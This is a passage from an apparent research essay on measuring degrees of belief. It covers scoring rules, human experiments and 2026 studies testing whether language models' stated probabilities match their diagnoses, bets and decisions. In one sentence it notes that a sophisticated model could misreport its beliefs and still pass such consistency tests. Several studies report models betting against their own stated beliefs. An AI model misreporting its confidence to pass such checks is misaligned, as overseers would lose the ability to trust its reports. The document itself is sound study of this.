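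In Karni's 2009 mechanism, the agent again reports a number *q*, and a computer draws a chance at random. If the chance is at most *q*, the agent gets a bet on the patch. If it is higher, the agent gets a raffle with that chance of winning the same prize. The agent's best report is its matching chance. Suppose this is 0.6 but the agent reports 0.7. If the computer draws 0.65, the agent gets the bet when it would rather have the raffle. If the agent instead reports 0.5 and the computer draws 0.55, it gets the raffle when it would rather have the bet.

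Both methods require the agent to weight the patch and the random device alike, and neither solves the problem of state-dependent utility. The agent with credence 0.3 and a matching chance of 0.6 will report 0.6 under both Karni's mechanism and the lottery payment. It will also report 0.6 under the quadratic rule if its utility in each state is proportional to the payment. A payment that makes an honest report best for one kind of agent can make a different report best for another.

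### What people do with the incentives

The methods also require people to respond to incentives that are hard to understand. In *Cognitive heterogeneity and complex belief elicitation*, Burfurd and Wilkening (2021) call the random-chance mechanism theoretically elegant but note the concern that some participants misunderstand it. Comparisons of such mechanisms with scoring rules have had mixed results.

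Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested lottery payment in a case where the right answer was in plain view. A computer picked a red or a blue urn at random, and the experimenters told each participant the chance that it had picked the red one. Participants then reported how likely the red urn was, with an $8 prize at stake. They made such a report in each of ten rounds. The experimenters told everyone that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group of students also saw exactly how their chance of winning depended on their report. The last column shows the overall chance when the red urn has probability 0.8:

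| Report on red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the group that saw the incentives, 41.5 per cent of reports differed from the chance the participants had just read. In a group of 60 who saw no numbers for the incentives, 21.7 per cent did. When the chance wasn't ½, the figures were 52.8 per cent and 20.3 per cent. Most of this gap came from reports that moved towards ½, which made up 28.3 per cent of the first group's reports on those chances and 5.8 per cent of the second's.

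People may misreport because, as the table shows, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises their chance in the bad case from 36 to 51 per cent. One participant wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance", and others described playing safe. But a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict who would misreport, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to be the explanation.

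Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that combined the two chances into an overall chance of winning. False reports on the off-centre chances fell to 39.8 per cent, still almost twice the rate among people who saw no incentives. They estimate that 38 per cent of the first group's false reports came from the task itself, about 25 per cent from difficulty in combining the chances, and the remaining 37 per cent from some other feature of the incentives. Another group learned about the incentives only through feedback after each round. Their false reports on all chances rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. When people chose among the pairs of chances with no mention of beliefs, a large majority failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance.

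The quadratic rule did no better on this test. When the chances were off-centre, 39.2 per cent of reports were false if people saw the rule's incentives and 25.6 per cent if they didn't. A later *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original laboratory data and confirmed the bias towards the centre under lottery payment.

Distortions of this size can change a study's conclusions. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men entered a tournament more often than women did, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with lottery payment for reported beliefs. When participants didn't see the numerical incentives, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women rated theirs, after adjusting for performance. When participants saw the incentives, the gap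 was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. A change in the men's actual confidence probably doesn't explain this, since the two versions differed only in what participants knew about the payment for their reports.

These results don't count against every use of payment. Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to known probabilities with lottery payment than with the ordinary quadratic rule, and earlier studies had found that paid reports were generally better than unpaid ones. But Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared complex payment schemes with unpaid reports online, and their results, as summarized in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, suggest that the theoretical advantages of payment don't always produce better data.

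A pull to the centre may also reflect a real belief. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a central bias in people's reported beliefs about a quantity whose possible values were all equally likely. They ruled out misunderstanding of the distribution, the payment scheme and hedging as causes. The reports fitted well-defined beliefs that differed from the truth, and participants' beliefs correlated with their bids in an auction. If that is right, people's credence doesn't always match the chance they have been given, even when they understand it. Correcting their reports to match that chance would then remove part of the belief the correction was meant to help measure.

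### Correcting the report afterwards

If a payment scheme distorts reports in a regular way, an observer can measure the distortion and reverse it. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, proposed a correction for attitudes to risk and the weighting of probabilities. Offerman and colleagues developed a more general method. They first pay a person by the quadratic rule for reports on events with known chances, and plot each report against the known chance. They then use this curve in reverse to correct the person's reports on events whose chances the person doesn't know.

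The agent with the risk function *x*² reports 0.64 for a known chance of 0.8. If it also reports 0.64 for an uncertain event, such as a different patch passing, the observer corrects this to 0.8. The observer doesn't need to know the risk function or the shape of the agent's utility, because the curve already includes their effects.

The correction is unreliable at ½, where the curve is flat and different credences produce the same report. When Offerman and colleagues tested 93 people on known chances from 0.05 to 1, the people reported ½ in 15.3 per cent of cases, although it was the right answer in only 5 per cent. In 2011, Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker proposed adding a fixed amount to one of the two payments. If this makes the payment for passing always the larger, the cautious agent never gains by moving its report to ½ for safety. With credence 0.6 it reports 0.36. It also reports 0.36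 for a known chance of 0.6, so the observer can infer that its credence is 0.6.

The correction in effect recovers the matching chance, so it relies on the same assumptions. Offerman and colleagues also asked people about the performance of stocks. The reported probabilities broke the addition rule, and the correction reduced these violations but didn't eliminate them. The remaining violations could come from non-additive credences or from a special attitude to unknown chances, but not from an attitude to risk that people apply to all chances alike. More reports of the same kind wouldn't show which of the two possible causes is responsible.

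### Asking instead of betting

The last anchor is evidence of confidence that doesn't come from choices among prizes, such as Joyce's direct comparisons of confidence or a person's unpaid answer to "how likely is it?" For a language model, this evidence could include its stated probabilities and patterns in its internal activations.

Asking an agent which of two events it is more confident in can succeed where bets fail, because the question involves no prize. For example, the agent with credence 0.3 and state-dependent utility will choose a bet on the patch over 400 raffle tickets, because the bet is worth 0.6 to it and the tickets are worth 0.4. But if an observer asks which event it is more confident in, it will name the raffle, provided its answer follows its credence. The same question with 650 tickets would distinguish an agent with credence 0.6 from one with credence 0.7, whatever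 their attitudes to risk.

It is hard to show that the answer follows the credence that guides the agent's choices. A person may have poor access to their own credences, or may say what sounds modest. A prize for honesty would give them a reason to answer carefully, but it would also turn the answer into a bet, and the agent with credence 0.3 would then say 0.6. In the urn experiment, almost four fifths of the reports were accurate when people didn't see the incentives. That suggests people are willing to repeat a number they can see, but it's weaker evidence that they can report a belief nobody has given them.

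A correlation between answers and bets helps only a little in fixing the scale. If people who report higher probabilities also bid more, their reports are probably related to their beliefs. But the ranking of people would be the same if everyone squared their credence before reporting it. To fix the scale, the observer would have to check that the agent says "60 per cent" when it holds 600 of the 1,000 raffle tickets, and also have reason to think that it uses "60 per cent" the same way when it talks about patches.

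An observer who knows both the matching chance and that prizes are worth the same in every state can identify the matching chance with the agent's credence, if credence follows known chance and one risk function covers both sources. The table takes the case in which the agent matches passing at 0.6, and shows how each anchor bears on the rivals to a credence of 0.6:

| Rival description | Convention | Known chances | Prizes worth the same in every state | Evidence from outside choice |
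|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6.4 or 3.98, with a rule to suit | Removed | Removed if known chances keep their own numbers | Untouched | Untouched |
| 0.7, with a risk function | Untouched | Removed if credence follows known chance and one risk function covers patches and raffles | Untouched | Removed if the evidence follows credence, on a known scale |
| 0.775, with the risk function *x*² | Untouched | Removed if credence follows known chance and one risk function covers patches and raffles | Untouched | Removed if the evidence follows credence, on a known scale |
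| 0.3 or one third, with state-dependent utility | Untouched | Untouched | Removed | Removed if the evidence follows credence, on a known scale |

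## Do language models choose as if they held a degree of confidence?

Matching chances and scoring rules work only if the agent wants the prize. A student in an experiment usually wants the $8, but a language model can't spend it, and describing a prize in a prompt doesn't give the model one.

### What can a bet be for a system that nobody pays?

Some experimenters use hypothetical stakes, such as an imaginary $100 that the model can bet on an event. Some also tell the model what to maximize. If the model follows that instruction, the observer knows its utilities, but a strange bet might only show that the model didn't follow it. Others give the model a task in which decisions have consequences, such as diagnosing a patient or releasing code. These tasks are closer to what people use models for, but the observer doesn't know how the model weighs one kind of mistake against another.

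Asking models which outcomes they prefer may not help much. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. But the preferences did not act as incentives, so a model might reliably pick one outcome over another in a questionnaire without doing anything differently to get it.

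In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that experiments on people usually assume something about preferences, such as that more money is better. But they think it is hard to justify any specific utility function for a language model, or to give the model a credible incentive in a simulation. So they ask whether *any* utilities would make a model's decisions fit its stated probabilities.

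*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) instead infers each model's utility function from the model's own estimates of its chance of success and the contracts it accepts. It found the decisions approximately rational given the estimates, and used the utility functions to measure risk aversion. The measured risk aversion depends on whether the estimates match the model's credences. Suppose a model accepts a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure only when it states a chance of success of 0.7 or more. If 0.7 is its credence, losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much to it as winning one. But if its credence is 0.5 when it says 0.7, it isn't risk-averse.

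### Two tests that don't need the utilities

Yamin and colleagues show a model a description of a patient and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that the number can't influence the decision, they show it the same description and ask for a diagnosis. The model's reply includes whether it can decide and what it would answer if it had to. The model can therefore call the patient ill, call the patient not ill, or defer.

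They compare the model with a near-rational agent, which has credences and utilities but doesn't always take the best action. It takes each action *a* with some chance *q*(*a*), and its chances maximize

Σ *q*(*a*) · EU(*a*) − *C*(*q*), summed over all the actions.

*C* is a penalty that makes it worthwhile to spread the chances over several actions. It must be strictly convex, meaning that the penalty for a mixture of two sets of chances is always less than the average of their penalties. One choice of *C* gives the logit rule that economists often use. Under that rule, the agent takes the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time if their expected utilities differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3. Other choices of *C* describe agents whose utilities have a random component, or agents reluctant to depart from a default policy, as many developers train language models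 to be.

The definition lets utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the description. Otherwise an observer could explain any pattern of decisions without mentioning credence, for example by assigning a higher utility to diagnosing patients over 50.

The first test is whether the stated probability reflects all the information that affects the model's decision. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, then classifies 40 of them as ill. If 0.3 reflects all the information behind those decisions, the 40 should be ill about as often as the other 60. But suppose 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the 60. The stated probability is accurate overall, since 30 of the 100 are ill, but the decisions reflect information that it doesn't. No near-rational agent with a credence of 0.3 in every case could produce this pattern.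 Yamin and colleagues prove that an attitude to risk can't explain it either, as long as a patient's description affects the agent's decision only through its credence.

A model that gave random numbers and acted at random would pass the first test. The second test therefore checks whether choices shift steadily as the stated probability rises. For each action, let *d*(*a*) be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient isn't. For a near-rational agent, the average of *d*, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, never falls as its credence in illness rises. Here is an example in which *d* is 0 for "not ill", 0.4 for deferring and 1 for "ill":

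| Stated probability | "Not ill" | Defers | "Ill" | Weighted average of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.88 |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, but the weighted average rises throughout. Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups from lowest to highest. Since the real values of *d* are unknown, they use a computer to find the values that make the smallest increase in the average between neighbouring groups as large as possible. They call this smallest increase the margin. If it is negative, no values of *d* would make the average rise from each group to the next.

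### How large were the violations?

Yamin and colleagues used hospital records for structural heart disease, a US health survey for diabetes, and two probability models that a pediatric specialist built for fever and infant crying. They took 200 patients from each setting and repeated the questions five times. They tested three language models, GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. None is its developer's newest model.

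All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the model's action. The table shows how much the action reduced the prediction error (mean squared error), averaged over the four settings:

| Model | Reduction in error (95% interval) | Average margin on the second test |
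|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 0.074 |

They conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair for the averages, but the results vary a lot by setting. In heart disease, the action reduced the error by 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and by 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. In diabetes, it reduced the error by about 30 per cent for Llama but made almost no difference for the other models. So a user can't assume that a model's stated probabilities are as complete on one subject as on another.

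The models did better on the second test. The margin was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the interval included zero, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke the rule. Llama's decisions about crying infants had the largest margin, 0.266, but by the direct statistical measure they also revealed the most information missing from the stated probabilities. So a model's choices can closely follow the order of its stated probabilities even when those probabilities omit much of the information that the choices reveal.

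Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the numbers were stable. When they told the models that squared error would determine their score, which should encourage honest reports, GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its answers by about 0.07, less than the 0.09 by which its answers varied when they repeated the original prompt. Llama's answers changed by 0.22, more than twice its ordinary variation. The researchers also asked for the probability of illness given each possible value of a missing fact, such as the patient's age group, and compared the weighted average with the probability the model gave without that fact. The two should be equal, but the gap was typically much larger for the models than for a statistical baseline, and no model was best throughout.

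### An order but not a scale

If a model passed both tests perfectly, would its stated probabilities be its credences? Suppose it states one of three probabilities for each patient, and it always decides between "ill" and "not ill":

| Stated probability | Its square | How often the model says "ill" | How often the patient is ill, whichever the model says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 10% | 15% |
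| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 90% | 80% |

The stated probabilities pass both tests, and so do their squares. The first test groups patients by the reported number and checks for further information within each group. Relabelling the numbers leaves the groups unchanged as long as different numbers get different labels, so even swapping 0.2 and 0.5 would not affect the result.

The second test detects that swap, because the model would then say "ill" 40 per cent of the time at 0.2, 10 per cent at 0.5 and 90 per cent at 0.8. But the test uses only the rank of the numbers. Squaring the numbers preserves their rank, so each of the five groups keeps the same patients and the margin doesn't change.

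The laws of probability don't rule out the squares. If the model reported 0.25 for "ill" and 0.75 for "not ill", the two would still add up to 1. The squares are therefore harder to dismiss than Zynda's 9*p* + 1, which everyone could agree to convert back into ordinary probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues' own theorem leads to the same conclusion. They prove that a model's stated probabilities pass both tests if and only if some near-rational agent, with those numbers as its credences, would produce the same data. (For this result, they relax strict convexity to ordinary convexity.) Since the squares also pass, a second near-rational agent, with the squares as its credences, would produce the same data. Both agents multiply credences by utilities and add, so they differ in their credences and not just in notation.

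Two agents with different credences can make the same choices if their utilities also differ. An agent that minds a false alarm as much as a missed illness will call a patient ill once its credence exceeds 0.5. One that minds a missed illness three times as much as a false alarm will do so once its credence exceeds 0.25. If the second agent's credence is always the square of the first's, they will call the same patients ill. When choices are partly random, a different cost *C* can offset the difference in credence even if the utilities are the same.

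The second test doesn't even establish the direction of the scale. The computer tries every possible *d*, so a model that reported 1 − *p* instead of *p* would get the same margin, with each *d* replaced by 1 − *d*. To rule this out, an observer has to make an assumption about utility, namely that calling a patient ill is worth more when the patient is ill. That assumption is hard to doubt in a clinic.

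Recalibration can't repair a failure on the first test unless it merges or splits groups. Yamin and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which adjusts the reported numbers to match observed frequencies without reversing their order. The failures remained, and the measured leak of information grew in 15 of the 16 combinations. One likely reason is that isotonic regression can map different reported numbers to the same value, which discards information.

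Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to failing to refute a report than to proving it. They add that a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. The derivation shows that passing falls short of proof even without deception.

### What a third state would add

All four medical settings have two states, ill and not ill. With three states, the full version of the second test can detect some distortions of scale.

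If a near-rational agent chooses each action with the same probability at two different sets of credences, it must also do so at any set on the straight line between them. At the halfway point, for example, each action's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities at the two ends, so the choice probabilities that are best at both ends are also best there. With two states, this condition depends only on the order of the credences, because any relabelling that preserves order keeps a number between the same two others. With three states, whether one set of credences is on the line between two others depends on the actual numbers.

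Suppose a coding agent cares only about whether its patch passes, and it reports the squares of its credences, scaled to add up to 1. For one patch, its credences in passing, partly passing and failing are ½, ½ and 0. For another, they are ½, 0 and ½. In both cases its reports equal its credences, and it releases the two patches equally often. For a third patch, its credences are about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, so it reports ½, ¼ and ¼, which is halfway between the first two reports. It releases this patch less often because it is less confident that the patch will pass. A near-rational agent whose credences matched these reports could not release the first two patches equally often and the third less often, whatever its utilities.

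The tests would not rule out other distortions. Suppose the agent reported the average of its credences and an even three-way split, so that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 became about 0.467, 0.317 and 0.217. An observer could compensate by doubling each action's utility in every state and subtracting that action's average utility across the states. An agent with these adjusted utilities that really held the reported credences would make all the same choices. The reports would make passing look about twice as likely as failing, when the agent actually considers it six times as likely. If the agent always took its best action, the tests would also fail to rule out the rival with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, because they let utilities vary with the state. More states would therefore narrow the set of possible scales without leaving only one.

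### Bets against stated beliefs

An observer who knows the payoffs can test the numbers more directly. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tried to set the payoffs through instructions. They took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models how likely each event was. They then gave each model a market price for the event and an imaginary $100, told it to maximize either money or the logarithm of money, and required it to bet.

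If a model is maximizing money, it should bet everything on the side that is cheap by its own estimate. With logarithmic utility, the best fraction to bet on "yes" is

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

where *p* is the model's credence and *m* is the price, provided that *p* is higher. A model with credence 0.554 and a price of 0.454 should bet $18.30.

With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than if they had never bet. Getting the size right takes some calculation, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether models at least bet on the right side. No model did so more than 79 per cent of the time under any condition, and the GPT models usually bet against their own stated beliefs. The models were fairly consistent in how they bet, though not with the beliefs they had reported. A model's bets under the two utility functions mostly took the same side, with a correlation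 of about 85 to 90 per cent.

Inability to bet doesn't explain this for the stronger models. When Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet perfectly, and every model except Gemma 2 chose the right side.

A better objection is that the models gave their beliefs before they saw the price. The betting prompt shows the price and asks for a new estimate, and a sensible forecaster might revise its view in response. The bet would then change the credence it is supposed to measure, which is an old problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that moves from 0.6 part of the way towards a price of 0.454 is still above the price and should still bet on "yes". Random variation could flip the side when belief and price are close, but it wouldn't make a model bet against its belief most of the time.

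The prompt's wording may have contributed. The printed prompt for the Metaculus bets gives one worked example, a bet on "yes", while the coin prompt gives an example for each side. The Metaculus prompt also describes the market as inefficient, although according to the paper's main text it stresses that the market is fair. Recording each model's estimate after it saw the price would show whether its bets contradicted that estimate or only the earlier one.

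These results may be compatible with the finding that models' contract decisions are approximately rational given their own estimates, although the two seem to conflict. Part of the contract study tests only whether a model accepts contracts when its estimate is above *some* threshold, and any distortion that preserved the order of the estimates would just move the threshold. Pal and colleagues compare each estimate with a particular price, so the estimates' actual values matter. A model whose reported estimates were in the right order but too high could pass the threshold test and still bet on the wrong side of many markets.

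In another experiment that also tests only order, Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers and measured whether the models stuck more often to the answers they were more confident in. Across four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. These models are now old, so the figures are better evidence that models' actions can fail to match their stated beliefs than of how often this happens in current systems.

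### Is there an ordering to start from?

The representation theorems assume a complete and transitive ranking, and the evidence that language models have one is mixed, even for recent models. The seven models whose choices a single ranking predicted well also passed checks of transitivity. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that frontier models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same question several times, but models with narrow additional training often do.

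Models' choices look less orderly under stricter tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varied outcomes by degrees and found an ordered trend in 77.2 per cent of its comparison blocks. But strict monotonicity, which requires every step to go in the right direction, averaged 59.5 per cent and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across models. A model can follow the overall trend and still get many of the steps wrong, which matters for measuring credence because the observer has to find the exact point at which a slightly better offer changes the agent's choice.

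Chawla, Thompson and Young (*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, 2026) tested whether random variation around a single ranking could explain such failures. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs from sets of 50 items, repeating each question with different wordings and in both orders. If one noisy ranking produced the choices, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete. Across the models and tasks, violations remained statistically significant when the wording and order were held fixed.

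Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. For Gemma 4 31B, one ranking was enough for the car dilemmas and for two factual tasks, comparing city populations and atomic half-lives, but judging jokes required about three. For GPT-OSS 20B, each factual task required about two rankings and the dilemmas about four. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the choices look as if several rankings produced them, not that the models contain these rankings.

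A mixture of credences could mislead an observer looking for a matching chance. Suppose that in half of its runs the coding agent has credence 0.8 that its patch will pass, and in the other half it has credence 0.4. Offered the patch or 600 of the 1,000 raffle tickets, it takes the patch half the time. The observer might call it indifferent and report a credence of 0.6, which the agent never has. The observer could discover the mistake by offering 500 or 700 tickets instead, because the agent would still take the patch half the time. An agent with a single credence of 0.6 and some randomness in its choices would take the patch more often when offered 500 tickets than when offered 700.

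Wording can also change the models' choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for high-stakes advice and stated the same probability as a chance of gain or as a chance of loss. The type of recommendation changed in 32.4 per cent of complete groups of questions, though it usually became more certain or less certain rather than reversing. Putting the probabilities into a standard form greatly reduced the effect.

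Some models are much less sensitive to framing than others. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), two of the six models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points between gain and loss wordings even when they could read more information. None of the six was a reasoning model, and the paper cites a recent finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this kind of framing. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that weaker models' decision thresholds shift between equivalent framings. An observer could test for this sensitivity by describing the raffle once as 600 winning tickets and once as 400 losing ones. If the matching chance changes, the observer can't safely report either figure as the agent's credence.

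Older models varied widely in how often their choices were intransitive. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long answers to questions, 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's testable judgements were intransitive, compared with 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. The order of presentation also affected consistency in one set of moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), where Llama 4 had a consistent ranking of moral principles when the situations came in one order but not when they came in the other.

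Expected utility requires more than a transitive ranking. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on four standard conditions for choices among gambles with stated chances. The model must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must be transitive. If it ranks one gamble between two others, it must value some mixture of those two equally with the one in between. Parts that two gambles share must not affect its choice between them. Because the prompt states the chances, choices that meet all four conditions reveal the model's utilities but not how confident it is in anything uncertain.

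Even the first condition, completeness, needs some interpretation for a language model, because the model can produce text that chooses neither option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore measures completeness by how much probability the model puts on the words for the options it was offered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a similar problem for economists' tests of consistent spending. The classical theory behind these tests assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, so tests of language models have to treat the prompt as something like a budget.

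When a model fails such a test, the observer also has to decide which assumption to give up. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that Allais's choices can be explained by giving up different assumptions. Most theorists take them to show that the parts two gambles share affect which one people prefer, but the philosopher Isaac Levi explained them by denying that people can compare every pair of options. If the coding agent made Allais's choices, the first reading would suggest adding a risk function and correcting the agent's bets on the patch for caution. On Levi's reading, the agent's probabilities and utilities could both be indeterminate, so the observer might have only a range of credences to report.

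## What supplies the numbers in experiments on language models?

If a model passed both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, its choices would follow the order of its stated probabilities, but its credences could still lie on a different scale. Researchers nevertheless put numbers on a model's confidence, and if its choices don't supply those numbers, some other part of the experiment must.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

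In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether a single hidden number for each case can predict a model's various answers about it. They use nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf and judges whether a given player is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and predicts whether the average result will be higher in one condition than in the other.

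Each setting had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked each model for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of likelihood: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five ranges of probability, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three forms each:

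| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | Points won on a bet if the patient is ill (1 lost if not) | Cost of missing an ill patient, relative to a needless screening |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

An agent that cares only about its average points or costs will make the same choice in all three columns of a row.

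Smolin and Wilder assumed that every case has a hidden value *z* between 0 and 1, which is higher when the model is more confident. They estimated how each output depends on *z*, inferred *z* for new cases from some of the outputs, and used it to predict the other outputs. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance. The weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden value made no detectable difference to the predictions.

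The model's stated probability was nearly as useful as all its other answers together, and for the best models it gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full set. So a capable model's answers about a case seem to vary together along a single line, but that doesn't explain why one point on the line should be called 0.8 rather than 0.9.

### The stated probability sets the scale

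The formula for decisions uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so they are 0 when *p* is ½ and about 1.39 when *p* is 0.8. For each decision *j*,

log-odds of acting = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × (log-odds of *z*).

Here α is the model's general readiness to act, and β, which must be positive, measures how strongly its action depends on its confidence. Each decision has its own α and β.

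Suppose the coding agent decides whether to release patches with α = −0.81 and β = 2. It releases a patch half the time when *z* is 0.6, and 88 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.8. An observer could double the log-odds of every *z* and halve β, or add 1 to every log-odds and subtract 2 from α:

| Scale | *z* for a certain patch | *z* at which the agent releases half the time | How often it releases that patch |
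|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Log-odds doubled | 0.94 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Log-odds raised by 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 88% |

The observer can make the same adjustment for all 13 decisions and for the two multiple-choice judgements, because the data also determine where those judgements switch from one option to the next. The spread of *z* across cases must change too, which is possible because Smolin and Wilder estimate it from the data with a fairly flexible curve. These outputs therefore do not determine the zero or the unit of the log-odds scale. Smolin and Wilder also tried replacing the straight line for each decision with a flexible rising curve. With enough flexibility, such curves could compensate for any relabelling that preserves order.

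Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's stated probability, averaged over cases with the same *z*, equals *z*. They acknowledge that this assumption sets the scale of *z*. A *z* of 0.8 therefore means that the model's answers fit a case for which it would typically say "0.8".

If the agent exaggerates and says 0.94 when its credence is 0.8, the fitted *z* will be 0.94, the fitted β will be half as large, and the predictions will be just as good. With three outcomes, the exaggeration would show because the stated probabilities wouldn't add up to 1. For example, credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.69, 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to 0.86. But all three of Smolin and Wilder's settings have just two states, so the exaggerated probabilities would still add up to 1.

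### What an instructed threshold can fix

Smolin and Wilder also fitted a version that includes the threshold *t* that each instruction implies, such as 20 per cent for a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. In this version, α and β are the same for all 12 decisions:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of *t*).

They fitted the formula to two of the three forms, or two of the three settings, and used it to predict the model's choices in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Weaker models' choices were much harder to predict in a form or setting that the formula had not been fitted to.

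The thresholds fix the spacing of the log-odds, so the observer can no longer rescale them. Doubling the log-odds of *z* and halving β would also halve the effect of *t*, whose value the observer knows. Suppose the model screens patient A at a threshold of 20 per cent as often as it screens patient B at 33.3 per cent. The odds at these thresholds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the model's odds for patient B must be twice its odds for patient A.

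The decisions don't fix the position of the whole scale. Adding a constant to every case's log-odds fits them equally well if the observer subtracts β times that constant from α. Suppose the model screens a patient half the time when the threshold is 20 per cent. Its credence may be 20 per cent if it is following the instruction exactly. But its credence could also be 33.3 per cent if it screens only when the odds are twice what the instruction requires, or 11.1 per cent if it screens at half the required odds. As long as the same factor applies to every patient and threshold, the observer can't tell from the decisions which credence is right. State-dependent utility could produce such a factor.

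The observer can fix the position either by assuming that α is 0, meaning that the model has no general leaning towards acting or not acting, or by going back to the stated probabilities.

Thresholds also depend on what the model takes "70%" to mean. A model might say "70%" whenever its credence is 0.6, and also act at a credence of 0.6 when told to act at 70%. Its reports and decisions would agree, although both numbers would be 10 points too high. Comparing reports with thresholds can therefore show that a model uses percentages consistently, but the observer has to assume that "70%" means a credence of 0.7 to the model.

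Bets and costs can help here because they can be stated without percentages. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted thresholds in all three forms were close to the instructed ones. The thresholds for Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and weaker models often needed more confidence to act when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold directly as probabilities.

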